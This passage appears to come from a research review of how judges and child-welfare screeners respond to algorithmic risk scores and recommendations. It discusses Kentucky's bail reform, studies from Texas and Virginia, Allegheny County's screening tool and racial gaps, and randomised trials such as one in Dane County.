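Megan Stevenson published the first study of the law, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, in 2018, using records of more than a million criminal cases. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law took effect. The rise was larger in the low and moderate risk bands. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the increase had disappeared, which Stevenson attributed to judges returning to their previous practices.

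The law had a much smaller effect on who stayed in jail. Stevenson and Doleac calculate that 63 per cent of low- and moderate-risk defendants got out before trial under the old rules and 67 per cent under the new ones. If judges had followed every recommendation, the rate would have risen by 37 percentage points instead of 4. Within a couple of years, the actual release rate had fallen below its starting level. Defendants who would have paid their bail anyway saved money under the law but spent only slightly less time in jail.

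Stevenson also found that missed court dates and arrests before trial increased. Some of that increase may have come from people who would have been free anyway but now had no money at stake.

The fading effect is weak evidence against anchoring as the main explanation. If hearing a risk band automatically influenced judges' decisions, the effect should have lasted as long as officers kept reading out the band. The evidence is weak because Kentucky replaced its tool in July 2013, so judges in 2016 were not hearing the same assessment as judges in 2011.

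A before-and-after comparison also cannot separate the effect of the recommendation from the effects of other changes made at the same time. House Bill 463 was about 150 pages long, and it also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours. Bail judges therefore saw fewer minor cases, and the remaining cases were more serious on average, which could have made judges look stricter than they were.

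### Separating the recommendation from the score

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) used the same reform to isolate the effect of the recommendation from that of the score. In most places the two arrive together, so nobody can tell which one changed the decisions. Kentucky has used algorithms to assess defendants since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. Judges there could hear a defendant's risk band well before the law attached a recommendation to it.

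Within 24 hours of a booking, a pretrial officer phoned the judge and described the defendant and the alleged offence, and the judge set bail in a few minutes. The officer could mention the defendant's risk band both before and after June 2011. The formula for the band did not change from 18 March 2011 to 30 June 2013. The law added a recommendation, but only for defendants below the high-risk cutoff of 14 points.

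Albright studied about 131,000 first bail decisions from those 27 months, excluding offences that police were now supposed to handle with a citation. The court records contained only the risk band, so she recalculated each defendant's total score from the underlying answers, which gave her a finer measure of risk than the judges had.

Her simpler method was difference-in-differences. It compares the change in a group that a policy affected with the change in a group that it didn't affect:

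effect = (low and moderate after − low and moderate before) − (high after − high before)

Suppose release without money bail rises from 40 to 55 per cent among low- and moderate-risk defendants, and from 10 to 14 per cent among high-risk defendants. The high-risk group had no recommendation, so something else, such as a general move toward leniency, must have caused its 4-point rise. If the same cause also added 4 points among low- and moderate-risk defendants, as the method assumes, the recommendation caused the remaining 11 points of their increase.

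In the real data, the recommendation raised the rate of release without money bail by 15 percentage points from a starting level of 31 per cent, an increase of about half. The rate rose at every risk score from 0 to 13. Among defendants who scored 0, it rose by 14.8 percentage points from about 60 per cent. Among those who scored 13, it rose by 10.1 percentage points from only 18 per cent, a much larger proportional increase.

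The method works only if the two groups' rates would have moved in parallel without the reform. They did move in parallel beforehand, but Albright could check this over less than three months, because the scoring had changed in March. The legislature had also passed the bill in February, according to Stevenson and Doleac, so judges had time to adjust before it took effect. If some judges adjusted early, the true effect was larger than 15 points.

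An effect of this size is compatible with Kentucky's high override rate. About 90 per cent of defendants fell in the low and moderate bands, but judges had been releasing only 32 per cent of all defendants without money bail. To match that practice, the legislature would have had to recommend release for totals below 4 instead of below 14. After a 15-point increase from 31 to 46 per cent, judges still rejected more than half of the recommendations, but they also released many people whom they would previously have required to post money.

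### Defendants one point apart

Defendants with 13 points are much like those with 14, but after the reform only those with 13 were recommended for release. Judges released 16 per cent of defendants with 14 points without money bail. Crossing the cutoff to 13 raised the chance of such a release by 12.7 percentage points.

The recommendation doesn't explain the whole gap at the cutoff. Judges also hear "moderate" for defendants just below it and "high" for those just above, and the share with an earlier felony conviction rises from around 40 per cent to around 60 per cent. Both differences already existed before June 2011, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting that from the later gap leaves 6.2 points attributable to the recommendation. Albright calls this approach differences-in-discontinuities and applied it at both boundaries between bands.

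| Totals compared | What differs between them | Gap in release without money bail before the reform | Gap after the reform | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 | "Low" or "moderate" label | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |
| 13 and 14 | "Moderate" or "high" label, earlier felonies and, after the reform only, the recommendation | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |

From a base of 16 per cent, 6.2 percentage points is an increase of almost 40 per cent. In an earlier draft, Albright made different estimation choices and got 7.6 percentage points. Some variation is expected because so few of the cases came before the reform. For instance, only 22 pre-reform defendants had a total of 18 points.

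After the reform, defendants on either side of the boundary between 5 and 6 points had the same recommendation, but judges released those labelled "low" 9.9 percentage points more often. If the groups were otherwise alike, as Albright assumes, the label alone caused the difference. She notes that Bo Cowgill's earlier research also found that risk labels affect criminal cases. This is good field evidence for the first laboratory prediction, that decisions move toward the score. It isn't evidence of anchoring, because a judge who hears only "low" or "moderate" has good reason to treat the two defendants differently and can't know that a single point separates them.

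### Whether judges already used the scores

Albright's calculation assumes that only the recommendation changed at the cutoff in June 2011. But the same law also made the risk band, previously an optional part of the phone call, compulsory. Stevenson and Doleac write that Kentucky's courts had not used the assessments consistently before then. For a judge who had never asked about the band, the reform introduced both a score and a recommendation on the same day.

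The court records don't show what officers and judges discussed on their calls, so Albright estimated how often judges used the band before the law required it by comparing cases on either side of the boundary between 5 and 6 points. The recommendation doesn't contribute to the gap between these cases, because it applied to both sides after the reform and to neither before it. If judges had heard the band in every earlier case, the gap should have been equally large in both periods. It was 7.9 points before the reform and 9.9 after, and from the ratio she infers that judges used the band in about 80 per cent of the earlier cases.

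In the other fifth of cases, the band was new, and its effect has to come out of the estimate. If R is the effect of the recommendation and L is the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high", then:

R = 6.2 − 0.20 × L

The label's effect, L, is at most 8.1 points. The gap at this cutoff was 6.5 points before the reform, and the label was present in 80 per cent of cases, so if the label caused the whole gap, L would be 6.5 ÷ 0.80 = 8.1. The recommendation's effect is 4.6 points if L is 8.1 and 6.2 points if L is zero. Divided by the base of 16 per cent, these figures give Albright's main result, that the recommendation increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30 to 40 per cent.

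The real uncertainty is wider than the range of 4.6 to 6.2 points, because that range depends heavily on the 80 per cent figure, which comes from noisy data. If judges had used the band in only 60 per cent of earlier cases, the same calculation would give a lower limit of 1.9 points, and at 50 per cent it would be about zero. These are worst cases, since they assume that earlier felony convictions made no difference to judges.

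Another of Albright's tests does not depend on the 80 per cent figure. She looked at defendants who faced a misdemeanour charge and had no risk factors (7 per cent of cases). Any judge could see that these defendants were low risk, so the "low" label should have given judges no new information. Yet release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 per cent. Together with the estimates at the cutoff, this makes it very likely that the recommendation itself affected judges' decisions, although the size of the effect near the cutoff is less certain.

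David Hausman's study of immigration detention, which Albright cites, is consistent with this finding. After US Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed release recommendations from its tool, release rates fell by half. But the agency changed the tool's predictions at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from removing the recommendations.

Kentucky's recommendation also had statutory authority. Judges might give less weight to advice from a county office or a software company.

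### Cover for a mistake

Albright argues that a recommendation can change a judge's decision without adding any information about the defendant, because it reduces her liability, meaning the blame she expects if the decision turns out badly. When a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the public can see the mistake, but the legislature takes some of the blame if it recommended the release.

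In Albright's model, the judge compares the expected cost of two decisions:

cost of release without money bail = chance of misconduct × blame for misconduct

cost of money bail = chance the defendant stays in jail × cost of jailing the defendant

The model assumes that a judge who sets money bail gets no blame if the defendant pays, goes free and offends, because the offence shows that she was right to be strict. Suppose a judge puts the chance of misconduct at 15 per cent and the blame at 10 units, so that her expected loss from release is 1.5 units. Money bail would leave the defendant in jail 60 per cent of the time, which she counts as a loss of 2 units, so her expected loss from money bail is 1.2 units and she sets it. If a recommendation reduces the blame to 6 units, her expected loss from release falls to 0.9 units and she releases the defendant, even though she still thinks the chance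 of misconduct is 15 per cent.

Albright argues that if recommendations worked only by telling judges about risk, Kentucky's should have had no effect, because judges already knew each defendant's risk band. But "moderate" is vague, and a judge could learn from the new law that the state considers moderate-risk defendants safe enough to release, and might then lower her own estimate of their risk. This can't easily explain the result for misdemeanour defendants with no risk factors, whom judges already knew to be safe.

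Judges may also have been avoiding extra effort. A judge who wanted money bail for a low- or moderate-risk defendant now had to give the officer a reason. A few words were enough, but when a decision takes only a few minutes, a small inconvenience could change it even if the judge isn't thinking about blame.

Direct evidence about blame is mostly anecdotal. Albright cites a news report that New York judges often said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. She also mentions Milwaukee's district attorney, who faced calls for his removal over the low bail set for a man who went on to kill. Critics argued, among other things, that the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment. Stevenson and Doleac earlier suggested that risk scores could give judges political cover for leniency. They also pointed out that New Jersey, where the jail population fell sharply,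 has judges appointed by governors who supported the reform, while Kentucky's judges must win elections.

### Telling liability from anchoring

Anchoring changes what a judge believes about a defendant or the bail amount she has in mind, while liability changes what she stands to lose. The 2011 reform added no new number, and in most cases the judge would have heard the risk band anyway, so ordinary anchoring on a score can't explain the rise in lenient decisions. A looser kind of anchoring could explain it, if judges started from the recommended decision and didn't move far enough away from it.

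Court records contain no estimates of risk, so they can't settle this, but three kinds of evidence could help.

| Evidence | What liability predicts | What anchoring predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Judges write down their own estimate of risk before deciding | Decisions change but estimates don't | Estimates move too |
| Nobody except the judge ever learns what the recommendation was | The effect disappears, since a secret recommendation gives no protection | The effect remains |
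| The public watches judges more closely for a while | The effect grows | The effect stays about the same |

Green and Chen asked some of their online participants for estimates and others for decisions, but those participants did not have to answer to voters.

Albright cites a 2012 study by Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl of cases in which someone had miscalculated the recommended sentence under sentencing guidelines. Recommendations that were mistakenly too high or too low changed the sentences that judges gave. An arithmetic error contains no information about the offender, so this effect looks more like anchoring than anything in the Kentucky data does. But a judge who didn't notice the error may have trusted the guidelines, and following the recommendation would have protected her from criticism even if it was wrong.

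### Judges facing an election

Elections increase the blame a judge can expect but don't change the algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied bail judges who run in competitive partisan elections in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*. Judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow the algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before an election, and their decisions returned to normal shortly after it.

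The liability explanation predicts this pattern. A judge who frees a high-risk defendant against the algorithm's advice a few weeks before an election gives her opponent an easy line of attack if anything goes wrong. It's harder to see why anchoring would vary with the election calendar, unless judges read the assessments more closely when they expect scrutiny.

However, judges may get tougher before elections, with or without an algorithm. Stevenson and Doleac cite research showing that judges give harsher sentences as re-election approaches. A tougher judge and a judge who follows the algorithm make the same decision about a high-risk defendant.

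The increase in detention of high-risk defendants fits both explanations, but decisions about low-risk defendants would help tell them apart. As an election gets closer, judges should follow more of the algorithm's recommendations to release people if they are using it as cover, and fewer if they are just getting tougher.

Pretrial misconduct hardly changed, even though judges detained more of the defendants whom the algorithm rated most likely to commit it. Angelova and colleagues conclude that public scrutiny, at least through partisan elections, won't lead judges to use algorithms more effectively. The same three economists have separately examined how accurate judges' overrides are.

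### Race, counties and individual judges

Albright's earlier study of the Kentucky reform, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), found that white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. She traced the gap partly to differences between judges and partly to differences within each judge's own decisions.

Judges in counties with larger white populations responded more strongly to the recommendation. This can widen a statewide racial gap even if no judge treats anyone differently because of race. Suppose one judge sees 900 white and 100 Black defendants a year, and after the reform her rate of release without money bail rises by 20 percentage points for each group. Another judge sees 100 white and 900 Black defendants, and her rate rises by 5 points for each group. Across both courts, the rate rises by 18.5 points for white defendants and 6.5 points for Black defendants.

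But that did not account for the whole gap. When Albright compared decisions by the same judge, she found that judges overrode the recommendation more often for Black defendants in the moderate band than for similar white defendants, which The Intercept also reported. In slides for a later paper, Albright compared defendants with identical risk scores and reached the same conclusion.

Differences between counties can't explain a racial gap within one judge's decisions. Such a gap is the closest the Kentucky research comes to the selective adherence that Skeem and colleagues found when they varied a fictional defendant's wealth. It is still weaker evidence than an experiment, because the officer also tells the judge about the alleged incident, while most of the score comes from the defendant's history. A gap may appear in the moderate band because "moderate" leaves a judge more room for interpretation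 than "low". The judge might expect a white defendant with that label to return to court but doubt that a Black defendant with the same label will.

Stevenson, by contrast, found that the reform had no effect on racial disparities in detention once she allowed for different trends in different regions. Both findings can be true because Albright measured whether the judge required money bail, while Stevenson measured whether the defendant stayed in jail, which also depends on whether the defendant could pay.

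Kentucky judges rejected the recommendation for large numbers of both Black and white defendants. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute blames the state's failure to release more people overall on the overrides for Black defendants, but these can't be the main reason because most defendants in the state are white.

### Texas and Virginia

Kentucky might be unusual, since its judges face elections and its tool was crude. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2018) studied a risk-score policy in Travis County, Texas, which includes Austin. It compared defendants who entered jail just before the policy began with those who entered just after. Judges released more people without requiring money, and pretrial detention fell, mostly among poor defendants. Violent offending before trial did not increase, although there were some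 signs of a small increase in non-violent offending.

Travis County's judges therefore moved in the same direction as Kentucky's, but the change did more to keep people out of jail than Kentucky's did, probably because it reached defendants who could not have paid bail. The study measures the effect of the whole policy, so it doesn't show how much the score itself contributed. Its estimate would also include the effects of anything else that changed in the county in the same weeks. The randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, avoids this second problem.

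Virginia's sentencing tool seemed at first to have no effect. After the state adopted it in 2002, the share of eligible offenders who received an alternative sentence fell from 34 to 33 per cent, and the share sent to jail or prison rose from 81 to 82 per cent. Stevenson and Doleac estimated in their 2018 brief that the number of alternative sentences would have risen by up to a quarter if judges had followed the tool.

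Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that the tool led judges to give longer sentences to offenders with higher scores and shorter sentences to those with lower scores. These effects can largely cancel out in a statewide average, so judges can appear to ignore the tool even when it influences whom they punish more severely.

As in Kentucky, judges seemed to use the scores less over time. The changes in sentencing did not robustly reduce reoffending. Stevenson and Doleac attribute this partly to judges' leniency toward young offenders. Being young raises a person's risk score considerably, but judges often see youth as a reason for mercy, and they kept giving young people lighter sentences than their scores implied.

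## Natural experiments in child-welfare screening

Allegheny County started using its screening tool in August 2016, so researchers can compare decisions before and after that date, much as they did with Kentucky's bail reform. Child-welfare records also allow two checks that Kentucky's court records did not. Pennsylvania law requires an investigation of every allegation of abuse, whatever the score, so those reports can serve as a comparison group. The investigators who visit families never see the score, so their findings are independent evidence of whether the screeners chose well.

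### The county's first evaluation

The county commissioned two Stanford University researchers to evaluate the tool's first version. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) compared about 31,000 children reported between January 2015 and July 2016 with about 34,000 reported between December 2016 and May 2018. They left out the tool's first four months because it then gave a score only if a child on the report was already in the county's records.

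The main method, an interrupted time series, measures whether a monthly rate jumps or changes direction when a policy begins. This matters because the share of children screened in was already falling before the tool was introduced. Suppose the rate falls steadily from 50 to 42 per cent, then stays at 42 when the tool is introduced. The average is lower than before, but higher than it would have been if the fall had continued. In Allegheny County the fall largely stopped, and nobody knows whether it would have stopped without the tool.

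Staff improved most clearly at choosing which children to investigate. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), a larger share of the children they chose to investigate turned out to need help, meaning that investigators opened a case or someone reported the child again within two months. Decisions to close reports did not improve, and new reports within two months became slightly more common among children aged four to six whose reports staff had closed.

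The county thinks a different policy caused that increase. Staff used to visit any household with a child under seven before deciding whether to investigate, and the county lowered the cutoff to under four when it introduced the tool. At the same time, it asked screeners, who had mainly gathered information, to start recommending decisions to their supervisors. The evaluation therefore measures the combined effect of the tool and these changes.

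### The racial gap in screening

*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) examines whether the tool changed how differently staff treated reports about Black and white children. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the tool under contract to the county. They disclose that they still work with the county and have interests in a data-analytics consulting company.

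Their records run from 2010 to 2020, but the main analysis stops in September 2019 to keep the pandemic from distorting the outcomes. It covers 79,725 reports, mostly about neglect, that staff were free to close. They counted a report as Black if it named at least one Black child, and used difference-in-differences to compare changes in the two groups, as Albright did in Kentucky.

Before the tool was introduced, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to screen in a report involving a Black child. The gap narrowed by 3.3 points, or 31 per cent, after its introduction. Some of the original gap reflected differences between the reports, such as the allegations and the children's ages. Among reports with similar features and the same risk score, the gap was initially 6.4 points and narrowed by 3.1 points, or almost half.

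The method again assumes that the two groups' rates would otherwise have moved in parallel. Rittenhouse and colleagues found no consistent trend in the gap beforehand, which supports this assumption. They write that they know of no other change to screening at the time, but the county's summary describes the new rule on home visits and the screeners' new role. Either change could have affected the gap if, for example, Black and white families in the reports had children of different ages. Adjusting for age groups reduces this problem but may not remove it.

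### From screening to removal

Screeners can affect foster-care removals only by choosing which families investigators visit. To measure that effect, Rittenhouse and colleagues used the abuse reports that state law requires the county to investigate as a comparison group. If judges or investigators had started treating Black and white families more alike for some other reason, the racial gap in removals should have narrowed for those reports too.

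The gap in removals within three months narrowed by only about 0.1 points for the abuse reports, compared with 1.8 points for the reports that screeners could close. The difference of 1.7 points is the tool's estimated effect, or 48 per cent of the earlier gap.

The estimate is imprecise, partly because the county had deleted its records of abuse reports from before 2015. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a narrowing of about 3.5 points to almost no change. Using only the reports that screeners could close, with records back to 2010, gives a more precise estimate of a 1.9-point narrowing but has no comparison group. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2023) also describes smaller racial differences after the county introduced the tool, with suggestive evidence that the gap in removals had disappeared.

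A smaller gap could harm children if staff achieved it by ignoring real danger. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore counted two kinds of probable mistake. A missed case was a closed report followed by the child's removal within six months, and an unnecessary investigation was one with no removal in that time. Missed cases fell from 1.50 to 1.17 per cent of reports about white children and from 3.02 to 2.70 per cent of reports about Black children. Unnecessary investigations also fell slightly for both groups.

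Investigating more families would normally reduce missed cases but increase unnecessary investigations, so a fall in both suggests that staff were making better choices about which families to investigate. These measures are rough because a family can benefit from an investigation that doesn't end in removal, and some removals are mistakes.

### What the default added

The racial gap narrowed most among reports with scores of 18 to 20, which the tool usually screened in by default. In that group, the gap fell by 6.0 points from 9.2. Rittenhouse and colleagues conclude that this default caused much of the effect.

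Between December 2016 and November 2018, staff still overrode the mandatory flag on 39 per cent of the reports that had it, screening in only 61 per cent.

| Risk level shown | Share screened in |
|---|---|
| Low | 31% |
| Medium | 42% |
| High, without the flag | 47% |
| Mandatory flag | 61% |

The 14-point step at the flag is the largest in the table, as an effective default would produce. But flagged families also had higher predicted risk, so staff might have investigated more of them anyway. Before they had the tool, staff screened in 75 per cent of the reports it would have flagged, compared with 61 per cent of flagged reports afterwards. These figures come from different samples, so the difference does not show that the flag reduced screen-ins, but it is a reason not to attribute the whole 61 per cent to the flag.

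A default can narrow a racial gap even if the staff using it don't think about race. Suppose staff would screen in 70 per cent of high-scoring reports about Black children and 60 per cent of those about white children. If the default leads them to screen in half the reports they would have closed in each group, the rates rise to 85 and 80 per cent, and the gap falls from 10 percentage points to 5.

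That can't be the whole explanation in Allegheny County. The default would have to prevent 65 per cent of closures to narrow the gap by 65 per cent in this way. Yet staff still closed 39 per cent of flagged reports, so the default could have prevented at most 61 per cent of closures, even if staff would otherwise have closed every flagged report. Rittenhouse and colleagues rescored every report with a later version of the model, so their high-scoring group doesn't exactly match the flagged reports. Even so, the difference suggests that the default changed more decisions about white families, or that something else also narrowed the gap. The change in missed cases fits the first explanation, since these fell by 22 per cent for white children and 11 per cent for Black children.

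The second version of the tool seems to have had a similar effect on high-scoring reports. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023) found that staff became substantially more likely to screen in children under the high-risk default. However, the share of investigated children whom the county accepted for services fell by 8 percentage points. Other policy changes may explain at least part of that fall, because acceptance also declined among children in the abuse reports that screeners could not close.

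Comparing children just above and just below the default's cutoff, who should be nearly alike, gives stronger evidence that the default matters. In *Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being*, Rittenhouse and her co-authors found that children just above the cutoff had fewer injuries and more preventive health care over the next two months. Their parents were also more likely to go to jail, apparently because investigators discovered crimes in the home. The default must have changed some decisions to have these effects, and those changes seem to have helped the children's health, at least.

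When Grimon and Mills gave child-welfare teams in Colorado a risk score without a default decision, the teams did not intervene more often with high-scoring children.

### A score only in the morning

A large county in the western United States accidentally created a different natural experiment when it introduced a risk score on 16 December 2021. Its computer system could display the score only in morning meetings, so afternoon teams made the same kinds of decisions without it. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) uses this difference to estimate the score's influence. Vaithianathan is also one of the two builders who studied Allegheny's tool.

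Each team had a supervisor and up to three caseworkers, who discussed as many as four reports an hour. They could close a report, send it for an informal assessment, or order a formal investigation. The score, from 1 to 20, was based on the family's history and not on the current allegation. The county told supervisors to treat it as one more piece of information.

Not every morning team looked at the score, so Haim and Vaithianathan estimated an intention-to-treat effect, which is the effect of making a score available whether or not the team looked at it. If reading a score lowered the chance of screening in by 8 percentage points, but only half the teams read it, the intention-to-treat effect would be a reduction of 4 points. An agency should expect this effect from installing the tool, but it understates the effect on teams that read the score.

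Teams chose whether to read the score and may, for example, have read it more often when a case worried them, so comparing teams that read it with teams that didn't could be misleading. After the tool's introduction, screen-in rates were 46 per cent where the team had used the score and 39 per cent where it had not, which could suggest that the tool caused more investigations. Haim and Vaithianathan estimate that making the tool available slightly reduced investigations.

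The full dataset has about 130,000 observations, each pairing one child with one report. The availability estimates use only about 22,800 of them, for which the county had recorded the supervisor at the meeting. Overall, availability lowered the screen-in rate by 3.6 points from 47.3 per cent. Adding up the coefficients from the version with the most adjustments gives a separate estimate for each risk category:

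| Risk category | Change in share screened in | Change in formal investigations | Change in informal assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | −3.7 points | +1.2 points | −4.9 points |
| Low | −4.0 points | +2.5 points | −6.5 points |
| Medium | −2.2 points | −0.6 points | −1.9 points |
| High | +4.8 points | +7.1 points | −2.6 points |
| Very high | +1.6 points | +3.0 points | −1.6 points |

Haim and Vaithianathan summarise the result as fewer screen-ins among low-risk reports and no increase among high-risk ones. The table supports this only loosely. The 3.7-point fall for very-low-risk reports is not statistically significant, although it was 5.8 points and significant before they adjusted for supervisors, dates and the features of each case. Making the score available had a significantly more positive effect on screen-ins for high-risk reports than for very-low-risk ones, so it may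 have led staff to screen in some reports as well as screen out others.

The researchers also write that the tool moved low-risk families from formal investigations to informal assessments. But in these estimates, informal assessments of low-risk families fell and formal investigations did not. The shift they describe appears when they compare cases in which the team used the score with cases in which it didn't, but it mostly disappears after adjustment.

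### Whether mornings and afternoons are comparable

Morning and afternoon cases had the same average risk score, 11, but after the tool was introduced, morning teams screened in 48 per cent of their cases and afternoon teams 37 per cent. Afternoon cases included more reports from medical staff and more concerns about parents' drug use. If a team didn't reach a report on a quieter day, the county also moved it to the afternoon or the next day, so the time of the meeting was not random.

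Researchers could subtract a permanent difference between mornings and afternoons if they knew its size from before the tool was introduced.

If morning teams had always screened in 15 points more than afternoon teams, the later difference of 11 points would mean that the score lowered the screen-in rate by 4 points, whereas an earlier difference of 8 points would mean that the score raised it by 3. The earlier difference is unknown because the county's older timestamps were too unreliable to separate morning from afternoon meetings. Haim and Vaithianathan call their method difference-in-differences, yet they also list the timestamps as a reason they could not carry out a simple version of it.

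Haim and Vaithianathan adjusted for the supervisor, the date and many features of the cases. This helps, but the unexplained difference between the sessions is about three times the size of the estimated effect, so a modest error in the adjustment could reverse the sign of the estimate. Afternoon teams may also have learned from scores they had seen in morning meetings, which would make the estimated effect too small. They doubt that this happened much, because caseworkers joined these meetings only a few times a month.

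### Colours that resemble recommendations

The county never told teams what to do at each risk level, but the screen showed a category and a colour from green to red beside the number. A team might reasonably take red as advice to investigate. Haim and Vaithianathan tested separately for this effect by using the exact probabilities behind the scores to compare reports just below and just above each boundary between categories.

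The study found no effect at most boundaries. Moving from high to very high, or orange to red, was associated with more screen-ins and more formal investigations. Moving from very low to low was associated with fewer screen-ins, which makes little sense as a response to a higher risk score. The study tested two outcomes at each of four boundaries, so one or two chance results wouldn't be surprising.

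The "low" and "moderate" labels had a much clearer effect on bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges heard only the label. The child-welfare screening teams also saw the numerical score. A team that knows one family scored 14 and another 15 has less reason to treat them very differently because one is labeled "medium" and the other "high".

### Why the effects faded

The effect in the western county was strongest in the first months and then weakened, although teams consulted the score more often over time. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that teams had either learned to ignore the score or learned from it. If they had learned from it, they would have applied those lessons in the afternoon as well, so the difference between sessions would shrink even though the score still influenced decisions.

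If the teams were ignoring the score, the fading here would be better evidence against anchoring than the fading in Kentucky, where the state replaced its tool partway through. This argument is tentative because of the uncertainty about morning and afternoon cases.

Some of Allegheny County's early results also faded. The Stanford evaluation found that staff became better at choosing which children to investigate but later lost some of that improvement, especially for Black children. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the overall racial gap in screening dropped sharply in the year the county introduced the tool and later widened again, although the gap stayed narrower among reports with scores of 18 to 20.

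The effect therefore lasted where closing a report required a supervisor's approval. Kentucky's recommendation was easier to reject, and its effect faded. These are only a few cases, but they suggest that a procedural obstacle continues to affect decisions after officials have lost interest in the information. Haim and Vaithianathan see a dilemma for agencies, because staff may stop using a score they can freely ignore, while a rule strong enough to change decisions limits staff discretion. They suggest that agencies could screen in high-risk reports by default and require teams to explain any override.

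### Experienced and newer screeners

Individual screeners may also respond differently to the same score. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) covers 28,736 Allegheny reports from December 2016 to December 2019. Chouldechova had earlier co-written work on the tool's development, fairness audit and deployment.

The study divided the 76 screeners by experience. Eleven seniors had handled at least 300 reports both before and after the tool arrived. Sixteen juniors had started after it arrived and handled at least 300 reports. The other 49 were mostly temporary staff. The groups received cases with similar scores, averaging about 13.

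Seniors screened in more reports at every score. Among reports with the same recorded features, the gap between seniors and juniors was about 10 percentage points at a score of 1 and 4 percentage points at a score of 20. The gap narrowed because juniors' decisions followed the score more closely. With each extra point on the score, the chance of screening in a report rose by 0.8 percentage points for seniors and 1.1 percentage points for juniors.

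Juniors may have relied more on the tool because they had never done the job without it. Seniors had learned to search the county's databases themselves and might have trusted their own reading of the records. But the score summarises records that screeners can also look up, so a junior who ignored it and read those records would still make decisions that matched it. Researchers can't check how juniors decided before the tool was introduced, because none of them worked there then. Supervisors said they sometimes gave complex cases to experienced staff, which could explain part of the seniors' higher screen-in rate.

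Cheng and Chouldechova looked separately at 1,494 reports with the mandatory flag, of which staff screened in 63 per cent. After accounting for the features of each case, they found no significant relationship between the exact score and the decision. This is consistent with the flag mattering more than the score, but the sample was too small to show that the score had no effect. Flagged reports could score only 18, 19 or 20, which leaves little variation to study, and the estimated effect of each point was larger than for other reports.

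### Staff compared with the algorithm alone

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, used a different baseline. They compared Allegheny staff's decisions with a hypothetical rule that let the algorithm decide, screening in every child on a report with a score of 15 or more. The rule would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the screen-in rates of Black and white children, while the gap in the staff's actual decisions was 9 points.

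The county then sent the researchers a corrected dataset, partly because the old one sometimes counted one child as several. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, repeated the analysis, and the main result held:

| Who decides | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
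| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Algorithm alone, at 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

Some of the algorithm's larger gap comes from the choice of cutoff. The rule would have led to investigations of 58 per cent of all children, far more than the staff investigated. If only children on reports with the mandatory flag had been investigated, the rates would have been 32.5 per cent for Black children and 20.8 per cent for white children, a gap of 11.7 points. That is still wider than the staff's gap, despite many fewer investigations.

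Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the comparison with the algorithm alone is purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to run without people. Cheng and colleagues agree about the tool's purpose, but they chose the comparison because critics feared that a county might one day automate these decisions to save money. Their comparison measures what staff added to the algorithm, whereas Rittenhouse and colleagues wanted to know what the algorithm added to the staff. Both groups can be right that the addition they studied narrowed the gap, because the algorithm alone would have produced a wider gap than staff did with or without it.

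A more serious question is how much the tool helped. In the corrected figures, the gap in real decisions narrowed by only 0.7 points after the tool arrived, compared with the 3.3 points that Rittenhouse and colleagues found. Stapleton and colleagues counted children instead of reports, used earlier records only from 2015 onward, and did not design their analysis to measure the tool's effect. The 2015 start could matter a lot, because the gap was unusually small just before the tool arrived. Rittenhouse and colleagues' estimate changes little when they start in 2013, but the contrast still suggests that the size of the improvement depends on how researchers count it.

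The correction also reversed a finding about accuracy. In the original data, the algorithm alone would have been correct for 51.0 per cent of children and the staff were correct for 46.5 per cent, judged by the outcomes the tool was built to predict. In the corrected data, the staff were correct for 50.4 per cent and the algorithm alone would have been correct for 48.4 per cent. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think their analysis can show which was more accurate.

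## Randomised trials of showing officials a score

When an agency introduces a risk score, it often changes other things too, as Allegheny County did with its rule on home visits. A randomised trial avoids this problem because chance decides which cases come with a score, so cases with and without one should be alike in everything else, including things nobody recorded. Researchers have run such trials with a bail judge in Wisconsin, hotline teams in two Colorado counties, and child-welfare supervisors in Pennsylvania. Officials could ignore the score in all of them, so the trials estimate intention-to-treat effects.

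### One judge in Dane County

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the first randomised trial of risk scores in a working criminal court. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a court employee numbered new cases in order of arrival. The judge at the first hearing received a printout only if the case number was even. The printout gave the defendant's PSA scores, a bail recommendation, and the age and criminal history used to calculate the scores. Only the employee knew which number came next, so prosecutors could not steer a case into one group.

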